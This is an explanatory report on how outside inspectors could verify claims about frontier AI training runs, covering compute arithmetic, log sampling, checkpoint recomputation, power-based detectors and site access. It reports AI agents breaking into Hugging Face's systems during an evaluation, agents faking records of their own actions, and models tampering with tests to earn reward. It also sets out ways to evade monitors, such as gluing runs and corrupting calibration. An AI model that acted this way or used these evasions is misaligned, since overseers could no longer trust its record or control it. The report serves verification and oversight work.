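# Inspection access rights for verifying frontier AI training runs

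## Frontier training runs and the right to inspect them

A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few private firms carry out these runs, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the firms' own statements about how much computation a run used, what data it used, and when it began or stopped. An inspection access right would let an outsider check such a statement. Depending on the claim, the inspector may need to walk through a data centre, read computer logs and source code, examine saved copies of the model, or question the staff who made the decisions.

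In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A run can therefore count as frontier when it finishes but not eighteen months later, so a rule that grants inspection of "frontier" runs has to specify the date at which the label applies.

### How a run proceeds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In the next stage, pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces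 a base model with broad knowledge.

Post-training makes the base model more useful, and a large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, with a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score the outputs. A reinforcement learning environment is a task with an automatic score, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. Environments matter to inspectors because a badly built one can reward the wrong thing (a model might earn full marks by tampering with the tests). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants anyone investigating an incident to study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

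The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that, since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A firm could take last year's base model, spend three months on reinforcement learning alone, and produce one of the best models in the world without any new pre-training. If frontier training runs are defined by the capability of the resulting model, this is one, and an inspector whose rights cover only pre-training would miss all of it.

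Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. People also use the word for the chips or their speed, which can lead them to confuse a data centre's speed with a training run's total. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the fraction of that speed actually achieved, and the duration of the run. For illustration, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. These four factors have to come from the data centre and its records, because nobody can determine them from the finished model.

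A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point during training. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, but an inspector can use them as dated samples of the run's history. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes checking a run by picking neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeating the training between them, and seeing whether the declared process leads from the first to the second. This also requires the code, data and settings for that stretch of training. Together with logs and checkpoints, these make up the training record, which an inspector can use to reconstruct a run and partly repeat it.

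A checkpoint differs from the product that customers use. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. An outsider with a customer account can use only the combined product, and so cannot easily tell what the model would do without the filters, let alone what it was like halfway through training.

### Who holds the evidence, and who could inspect it

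The developer holds most of the training record and employs the people who remember why they made each choice. Some developers pre-train on their own chips, but others rent them from a cloud operator, which has its own record of which chips were busy and when. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes "compute accounting", in which data-centre operators keep a register of workloads and show that a large enough share of their chip-hours went to something other than a big training run. The operator's evidence is valuable because it does not come from the developer. However, a register of busy chips does not reveal what the model learned, and the operator has a financial interest in keeping the developer as a customer.

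Chip suppliers know how many chips they delivered and to whom. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme that starts from the hardware needs few companies to cooperate. Suppliers might also build reporting into the chips themselves. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such hardware could help confirm facts such as the compute used, the quantity of data, the number of parameters and the amount of reinforcement learning. Expert estimates gathered by the UN Scientific Advisory Board of what it would take to make this work between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

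Governments, international bodies and independent evaluators are mostly potential inspectors, with little evidence of their own. In one scheme that the UN board outlines, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud operator would confirm the notification before releasing the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) contains a more intrusive proposal, under which inspectors would receive all the code used for training on monitored clusters. For agreements between states, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the party that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, though a state may have to be both at once.

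An inspector is any outsider assigned to check a firm's or a state's claims, whoever sends them. Working inside a firm's building does not by itself make someone an inspector. Goodfire, a research company that studies the internal workings of models, agreed in November 2026 to analyse OpenAI's models during training runs. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for that work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. Goodfire acts as a contractor when it helps OpenAI debug a run, and as an inspector to the extent that it checks a claim on behalf of people outside the company.

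### The five parts of an access right

An access right entitles its holder to see a place, system, record or person, and the inspected party has a duty to honour it. Its value depends on the answers to five questions.

- Who may enter? The answer has to cover the individuals as well as the organisation that sends them. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the teams now assessing it, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.
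- What may they see? Access to records does not bring access to people, or the reverse. One critic complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack, where employees talk to one another.
- When may they come, and for how long? SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biological capabilities of models, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.
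- What may they take away or publish? Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.
- What follows a refusal? It could be a fine, a halt to the run, or only a sentence in a public report. Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes some of what employees tell it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, under terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

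The fifth part most clearly separates a right from a permission. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models before their release, and Brundage and colleagues credit pre-deployment tests by the institute and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from the two firms. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. The institute's useful work gave it no claim to test the next model, because the firms had granted access voluntarily and could withdraw it without breaking any obligation.

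Contracts are harder to classify as rights or permissions. While a contract runs, the firm owes what it promised, so an assessor with a four-month agreement has something like a right for four months (less, if the terms let the firm leave early), but the firm has no obligation to sign again. A contract can also last a long time but let the firm choose which staff and records the assessor sees, in which case the second part of the right is still close to a permission. Brundage and colleagues observe that access to non-public information usually rests on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge even which kind of access an assessor had.

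When a company publishes a compute figure, it informs readers, but it chooses which figure to release, when to release it and what to leave out. Companies also have good reason to keep some details secret, since publishing them would help thieves or competitors. Access rights are meant to let someone outside the company see those details without making them public.

### Verifying a claim, testing a model, auditing a company

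This became urgent in the second half of 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in July, agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "slower pace" in developing advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and both firms signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside assessment. A firm will be reluctant to give up an advantage by slowing down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too, so any agreement on pace needs a way to check compliance.

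OpenAI had already said in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Such a check would have to cover these claims. Three kinds of outside scrutiny might seem able to confirm them, and people often use their names interchangeably.

Testing means giving a model questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Within limits, it can show what the model can do and how it behaves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is difficult to be sure results mean much outside the test setting. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. Even a perfect test could not verify OpenAI's pause, because a model's answers do not show whether its training stopped for two weeks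 in the summer.

An audit of a company's procedures looks at how it makes decisions, what records it keeps and whether staff follow the rules. An auditor could find out who ordered the pause, who had the authority to lift it, and whether the order reached the teams concerned. That evidence is useful, but it would not prove that the chips stopped.

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a particular claim or commitment is true. Here it would require the scheduling logs of OpenAI's clusters for the two weeks, the dates of its checkpoints, and some assurance that the same work did not continue on chips elsewhere. It would also require agreement on what the claim covers. OpenAI's wording refers to "latest models intended for deployment", so it could allow reinforcement learning on research models during the pause. The company also said that smaller-scale training was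 under way while the largest run was on hold, so evidence that chips were in use would not by itself show that the claim was false.

The terminology is not settled. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" broadly, to cover both verifying claims and evaluating systems and practices. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes third-party assessment from broader auditing and from checks on regulatory compliance. A single assignment can also combine these activities. Apollo is to assess whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the models do so under demanding tests. The first question is about how the models were trained, so finding no subversion in the tests would not answer it.

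The distinction affects how much confidence an outsider can claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They judge the upper two levels not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Many of today's assessments therefore take some of the company's statements on trust, but with a claim such as OpenAI's pause, the statement itself is what needs to be verified.

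## What must be proved about a training run, and the evidence that proves it

Outsiders may want to verify five claims a firm makes about training: that it paused, that a run used no more than a stated amount of compute, that no other large run took place, that the firm used the data and methods it declared, and that training did not reward dangerous behaviour. The claim about data and methods is mostly about something that happened, so the training record should contain traces of it. The other four are mostly claims that something did not happen, and an event that never took place leaves no traces to check.

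An inspector can support a claim that no forbidden work took place only by listing everything that could have done the work and accounting for what it did instead. One log of a secret run is enough to prove a violation, but logs of permitted work are little evidence of compliance, however many there are, unless the inspector also knows that they cover every chip and every hour.

### The run used no more than a stated amount of compute

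Suppose a firm declares a model with 500 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those that help to process any given token (a word or piece of a word). During training, each active parameter accounts for about six operations per token: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. The run therefore needed about

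6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^14) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

The hardware gives a separate estimate. The firm declares 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second (that of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic), running for 90 days at 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the chips performed about

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10^6) = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

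The two figures agree to within 3%, but that doesn't prove the claim. An inspector can count the chips, confirm the dates and look up the peak speed, but the 40% utilisation figure comes from the firm. If true utilisation was 45%, the chips performed about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which leaves about 4 × 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for, enough to train a second model with 100 billion active parameters on 64 trillion tokens. It is also nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

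Each percentage point of utilisation in this example is worth about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would have to know the utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points. A chip count cannot provide that precision, so the inspector needs usage logs that show which job occupied which chips, for how long and at what rate.

Even then, a gap between 40% and 45% could be innocent. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, so the chips perform more operations than the model's mathematics requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses separate measures of utilisation for the operations performed and the operations required, and a limit on compute has to specify which it counts. The limit should also specify whether it includes the operations used to generate text during reinforcement learning.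 Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, which the six-operation formula leaves out.

An inspector without trustworthy logs could assume that the firm used its chips as efficiently as anyone plausibly could, and ask it to account for every chip-hour. The same report says that training commonly runs at around 50% of peak speed. At 50%, the declared run would need about 169 million chip-hours, but the firm had 216 million. The firm would have to explain the other 47 million even if it had honestly achieved only 40%. An assumption strict enough to expose cheating can therefore also make an honest firm with inefficient code look suspicious.

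### Checking a sample of the logs

A run of this size produces far more records than inspectors could examine, so they would check a random sample. If 1% of the logged work breaks the rule, each draw has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that 299 independent draws are all clean is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so inspectors would have just over a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

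If 1% of the logged work breaks the rule, an inspector needs 299 random samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This number barely depends on the size of the log, but it rises to 2,995 if only 0.1% of the work breaks the rule. A clean sample of 299 means that a firm with violations in at least 1% of its logged work would have had no more than a 5% chance of passing, not that the firm is 95% likely to have complied.

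The calculation assumes that the logs are complete. If the firm leaves a secret run out of them, the inspector won't find it even by reading every record. The samples must also be independent. One percent of a 90-day run is about 22 hours, and a firm might do all the forbidden work in a single stretch. An inspector who reads 299 consecutive records from one afternoon has in effect taken one sample, with roughly a 1% chance of hitting that stretch. The firm must also be unable to predict which records will be drawn, or it can clean up those records beforehand.

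A third assumption is that the inspector recognises a violation on seeing it. If half of the violating records look compliant, the chance of detecting a violation with 299 samples falls from 95% to 78%.

### No other large run took place

An inspector with complete logs of the declared run still can't tell from them whether the firm trained something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this problem into undeclared work in known data centres and work in undeclared data centres or collections of chips. The inspector has to rule out both, because a firm that wants to cheat will choose whichever is less well guarded. The firm could also stay just below the limit in each category and exceed it overall, so the paper suggests setting a lower limit for each.

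Much of the later work on this problem draws on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a monitoring system with three parts. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Data-centre owners would keep a training record that explains each saved copy. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors would know how many there were and could visit a random sample.

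The number of inspections needed is calculated much as it is for logs. In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP takes a year and occupies about 4,000 of a firm's 100,000 H100s. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 4% chance of having been used in the run. If it was used, and saves a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of having saved one in the past month. Each inspection thus has about a 3.8% chance of catching the run, and about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance. If the run could be anywhere among 10 million chips, about 6,000 inspections a year would be needed, or about 77,000 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP.

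Shavit estimated that roughly 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, assuming somewhat faster chips and 1,000 chip inspections per inspector each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But Shavit also assumed that every relevant chip had the logging software. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to tell AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the system would not provide any guarantees about them.

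Exempting small data centres creates a similar gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together over a network. It suggests limiting the flow of data in and out of each group. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and an outside connection that can send text to users but is too slow to exchange the updates that training requires.

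Inspectors may also be able to detect training from outside the computers, by measuring power use. In a typical large run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the time windows without a large run. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

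They then tested eight ways of hiding training. Only one, extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle, beat the detector. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, although the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training experiments, this method also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same performance.

These results are encouraging because the meter can sit outside the operator's control, but all the power readings were simulated, and nobody has yet shown that the results hold in a real data centre. The detector looks for a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. A firm could exploit this by claiming that suspicious activity was some other kind of work.

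An operator can compromise a monitor that has to be calibrated on examples of normal work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a monitor that measures the electric current supplied to a chip. If the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is recording its reference data, the monitor can later classify training as normal and give no sign that anything is wrong. The inspector therefore needs to control the calibration as well as the sensor.

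"No other large run" is the hardest of the five claims to prove, because inspectors have to search places that the firm has not mentioned and can never be sure they have found them all. Sensors only help at sites where someone has installed them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a cluster, but explicitly leaves undeclared clusters out of its scope. To find those, inspectors would have to rely on chip sales records, visits to suspicious sites, employees who come forward, or intelligence agencies.

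### The firm used the data and methods it declared

Shavit gives several reasons why repeating the whole run and comparing the results would not work. It would cost as much as the original run, require the firm to hand over its secrets, and produce slightly different weights because of small variations in the hardware. A new random starting point would make the weights differ much more. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs of the same procedure from different starting points end with different and equally valid weights.

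An inspector can avoid most of these problems by recomputing short stretches of the original run. Shavit adapted this idea from proof-of-learning, an earlier method that lets developers show they trained a particular model. Combined with the safeguards in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the method works as follows.

1. Before training, the firm gives the inspector hashes of the code, settings, starting model and data. It can keep the files secret for now, but it can't change them later without the hashes failing to match.
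2. During training, the firm regularly saves checkpoints. Each must include the weights, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust them, the position in the data, and the state of the random-number generator. The weights alone are not enough to continue the run in the same way.
3. When training ends, the firm seals the record by linking the hashes of its entries, so that any later change would be visible.
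4. Only now does the inspector choose stretches of the run at random.
5. On a computer that both sides trust, the inspector loads the checkpoint before each chosen stretch, supplies the recorded data in the recorded order, and runs the recorded code.
6. The inspector compares the resulting weights with the firm's next checkpoint. If the difference is larger than hardware variation can explain, the record is false.
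7. If the weights match, the inspector examines the data and code for that stretch to see whether they fit what the firm declared.

Step 7 matters because recomputation shows only that the record is accurate, and a firm could accurately record training on prohibited data. Xia and colleagues therefore say their method does not cover harmful data that the provider has openly declared.

Researchers demonstrated working versions on much smaller models in 2026. Xia and colleagues audited fine-tuning, in which a provider adapts an existing model for a client by training a small set of additional weights. Their prototype detected a false report about the size of an update to a model with 7 billion parameters. In separate experiments, they exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7–14 billion parameters.

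They also tried to save effort by using the provider's own logs to pick out unusual steps for closer checking. Across three test runs, these steps included 9 of 15 secret changes to the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. Compared with random sampling, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two types of learning-rate change, but audits for skipped updates took 38% longer. The researchers set the number of checks using knowledge a real inspector wouldn't have, namely where the violations were, so the savings are probably a best case.

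Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B* how their company, Gensyn, pre-trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters and published its data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can recompute any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Exact matches are normally impossible across different types of chip, because computers round numbers after each addition and the order of the additions affects the answer. Gensyn fixed the order everywhere, which slowed the computation somewhat.

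If results must match exactly, a developer cannot pass off cheating as rounding error. However, the model in the compute example has about 300 times as many active parameters, and its developer would not publish everything. *OVIG* (2026) considers exact recomputation difficult when training is optimised for speed, so it accepts small differences within a limit set by experiment. It also considers cryptographic proofs, which could avoid revealing the data, still too costly for routine training of large models.

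A firm could forge the training record to defeat recomputation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "gluing", which means joining pieces of different runs and presenting them as one. Recomputation would fail only at the joins, which random samples will probably miss. A firm could also write fake training code that copies the expected weights from a file disguised as data. Possible defences include requiring a random starting point and a random data order, and checking that each checkpoint shows signs of memorising the most recent training data. The report calls these defences promising, but researchers have done only limited testing and may not have thought of every attack.

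Reinforcement learning weakens some of these defences. The model generates much of its own training data during the run, so the firm can't submit hashes of that data beforehand or put it in a random order. Shavit identified this as an unsolved problem in 2023, and it has become more important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The firm can still record the data as the model produces it, but the inspector has less assurance that the record is genuine.

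Very small violations are hard to catch with any method based on samples. In Xia and colleagues' calculations, checking 10 steps out of 200 gives a 41% chance of finding at least one altered step if ten were altered, but only a 5% chance if one was. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. They propose having many volunteers check individual steps until they have covered the whole run, which requires publishing the entire record.

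An inspector who suspects that the firm used particular data without declaring it may find a clue in the model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a model with an earlier reference checkpoint to infer whether specific prompts were used in reinforcement learning. Prompts that the earlier model already handled well leave only a faint trace, so a negative result for such prompts is weak evidence that the firm did not use them.

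### Training did not reward dangerous behaviour

The firm and the inspector must first agree on which behaviour counts as dangerous. Tampering with tests or breaking out of a restricted computer system would be obvious candidates. The inspector then needs to know what the model did to earn its rewards, which the rewards don't show. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends keeping a full log of every attempt, since the score goes up when the model cheats.

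The evidence consists of the reinforcement learning environments, the programs that score the model's attempts, and complete transcripts of those attempts with the reward for each. If another AI model did the scoring, the inspector also needs a saved copy of that model.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a developer's own audit of this sort across 147 environments. Every one to three days, the developer examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. It searched automatically for warning signs, such as attempts to read the scoring program's files. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, it reconstructed the work that earned the score and checked what that work did.

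Inspecting the highest-scoring sessions makes sense because successful cheating produces high scores. But that covers only 441 sessions per round, and a model could receive a moderate reward for dangerous behaviour in thousands of others. Suppose the model behaves dangerously in 1% of the sessions in just one of 147 equally large environments. A random sample of 299 sessions from all the environments would have about a 2% chance of including an example. To have a 95% chance of finding one, whichever environment it was in, the inspector would need 299 sessions from each, or about 44,000 in total. People could not read that many closely, so the inspector would probably have to rely on automated searches or another AI model, which might not recognise the behaviour.

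An inspector can also rerun recorded actions in an environment to see whether they produce the recorded rewards. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) does this for every step in its small experiments and uses linked hashes to detect later changes to the records. It does not claim that the original logging was honest. A firm could leave out an environment it wanted to hide, and the remaining records would still pass. An inspector would need to compare the logs with the checkpoints and total compute to find out whether any training was missing.

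### The firm kept its promise to pause or slow down

A pause is easier to check than a promise never to do something, because it has a start and an end. But even a two-week pause can still involve a lot of compute. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would perform about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

When the pause begins, the firm could give the inspector a hash of the latest checkpoint from each paused run. When the pause ends, the inspector could recompute the first stretch of each resumed run from that checkpoint. If the results matched the firm's, that would show that the official run had not advanced during the pause. The firm might still have continued training a copy and used what it learned to improve the official run later. To rule that out, the inspector would also need logs for all the firm's chips during the pause and evidence that the firm was not using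 any others.

Power readings might reveal continued pre-training by its rhythm, but they may be less useful for verifying a pause in reinforcement learning like the one OpenAI announced in August. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, as a model does when serving customers, and Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector to distinguish training from that kind of work.

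To verify that a firm is training more slowly than it had planned, an inspector also needs to know the original plan, which only the firm knows. The firm could give the inspector a sealed copy of its schedule in advance, but it would then have a reason to overstate how fast it planned to train. A fixed limit on compute per month would be easier to verify, but it would not necessarily slow the growth of the models' abilities, since better algorithms can get more out of the same compute.

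### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, groups possible verification methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and using several together would make cheating much harder. The table gives the paper's assessment of each layer.

| Layer | What it would give an inspector | Main difficulty |
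|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data that each chip used | Existing features are probably too easy to break, and replacing chips is expensive |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The most informative taps require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | An estimate of total chip use, to compare with declared work | The estimate is imprecise, so small runs could escape notice |
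| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees who know about a violation | A firm might involve only a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts and the firm's claims | Employees might lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information obtained without the inspected party's cooperation | Other parties cannot easily check it |

The technical layers still need a lot of work. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of the relevant type. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. A single network tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to discard most of the data. Nobody has worked out how to prove, even from good samples, that a cluster ran only the declared program.

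Methods that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project might involve many potential witnesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will be effective, while the RAND paper describes their reliability as unclear. Caution seems justified, particularly as AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about any given run.

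*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research before anyone can use them. The demonstrations of 2026 have made recomputation more credible for small models, but they haven't overturned that conclusion for frontier training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates several methods as requiring research and development. It found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it starts.

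Both reports address possible cheating by governments, which have the money and expertise to tamper with chips and sensors. A private firm would usually have fewer resources, so less robust methods might be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also argues that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and install cameras do not have to wait for chips that can securely report their own location.

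## Access to sites, systems, records and staff

To check the five claims, an inspector might ask to enter data centres, interview staff, and examine cluster logs, training code and data, reinforcement learning environments, checkpoints and internal documents. Each form of access helps to check only some of the claims, and each exposes different secrets.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes diffuse secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from concentrated ones, which someone can pass on in a few sentences. Training data is mostly diffuse, so inspectors can't carry off enough to help a competitor if they work on the firm's own computers and the firm limits how much data can leave those computers. A model's architecture is concentrated. Limits on data transfers can't protect it once an inspector has understood it, so the firm has to rely on a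 confidentiality agreement.

### Entry to data centres

Inspectors enter a data centre to find out how many chips it holds. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, installed eight to a server, and hands over a list of 12,500 serial numbers. The inspector picks 299 servers from the list at random and looks for them. If the developer has secretly moved 1% of the servers elsewhere, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 299 will be missing. Even 1% can matter, because 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The inspector also has to look for servers not on the list.

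A chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit. To detect later changes, inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on server racks to show whether anyone has opened them, and cameras at the loading bay to record equipment coming and going. These measures support the claims that depend on a complete list of chips: the compute limit, the absence of another large run, and the pause. They don't reveal what the chips were calculating, so a data centre could pass every count while running a prohibited job.

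A firm could install empty casings with genuine labels, move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, or feed old footage to a camera. Inspectors could respond by making the sampled servers perform a short calculation, visiting several sites on the same day, and bringing their own cameras.

Seals would slow down repairs, because technicians would have to break one whenever they replaced a faulty part. Visitors to a data centre may also learn how the firm connects its chips, which is a secret, and how it guards the building. Nuclear inspection offers a way to limit what visitors see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that IAEA inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and that the inspected state may send someone with them. In a data centre, these points could be the loading bay, the server halls and the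 power supply.

### Cluster and scheduling logs

In a large cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips. Its log typically records who submitted each job, which chips it used, and when it started and stopped. The log is the main evidence that a developer has kept to a compute limit or a pause, and if it covers every chip, it also helps to show that no other large run took place.

The scheduling log does not show what a job did. A developer could label a training run as routine testing, split it into many small jobs, or delete it from the log. METR found a similar weakness when it tested how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made anyone much less likely to check it. A developer could mislead inspectors just as easily if the scheduling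 log records only the name that the job's owner chose.

A log kept honestly may also be incomplete. Charnock and colleagues report METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of compute. An inspector should therefore compare the log with records that other people or devices produced, such as electricity readings, invoices and the chips' activity counters. To hide a run, a firm would have to falsify all of these records consistently.

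The log is small, but it shows how the firm divides its compute between projects. A competitor could learn from a single line that a third of the chips are being used for a new type of model. The firm could replace project names with codes and still let the inspector add up the chip-hours, but the inspector would need to examine the projects behind some of the codes to check that they were labeled accurately.

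### Training code and data

Code and data are central to verifying that a firm used the methods it declared, but on their own they show only that the firm has them. Without recomputation, the firm could present a cleaned-up version of the code that it never ran, or remove prohibited files from the dataset before the inspection.

Inspectors can also use the code to check claims about compute. It shows whether a job trains a model or only runs one, and whether the logged operations include repeated calculations or text generation during reinforcement learning.

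This is among the most expensive access for a firm to grant, because the code contains concentrated secrets that it can't take back. Apollo Research suggests three ways to begin with less:

- The firm shares only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.
- The firm and the evaluator study an older run, whose secrets have lost some of their value.
- The evaluator sends instructions for an AI model to grade the training data, and the firm runs them and returns the scores.

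Apollo Research proposes these as pilots for developing the methods, and they seem sensible for that purpose, but they are weaker as ways to verify a claim. A narrow slice is a fair sample only if the inspector chooses it after the firm has sealed the record. An older run provides no evidence about the current one. If the firm grades the data itself and returns the scores, the inspector has to trust that it used the real data and reported the results honestly.

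### Reinforcement learning environments

Training environments and transcripts are the main evidence on whether training rewarded dangerous behaviour. An inspector with direct access to an environment can try to cheat in it and see whether the scoring program rewards the attempt. The transcripts then show whether the model ever found the same trick.

To interpret the transcripts, evaluators need more information about the training method. A developer might give a bad attempt a low reward, or discard it before the model learns from it. The attempt would appear in a full log either way, but its effect on the model would differ. Apollo Research therefore expects evaluators to need technical details such as the reinforcement learning objective and how the developer filters attempts, which are concentrated secrets.

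An inspector who sees only the environments can also miss errors in the surrounding system. Charnock and colleagues describe an error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. That could teach a model to make its reasoning look good instead of reporting what it is doing. An inspector could examine every task and find nothing wrong, because the error was in how Anthropic had configured the reward.

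The firm could falsify this evidence by leaving out an environment, and the model can falsify it too. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, they found that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained techniques for faking the record of the agents' own actions. They also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing because their working environments had reset or shut down early. These transcripts came from a test, not from training, but a training log could have the same gaps. An inspector should compare transcripts with records that the model can't alter, such as network traffic.

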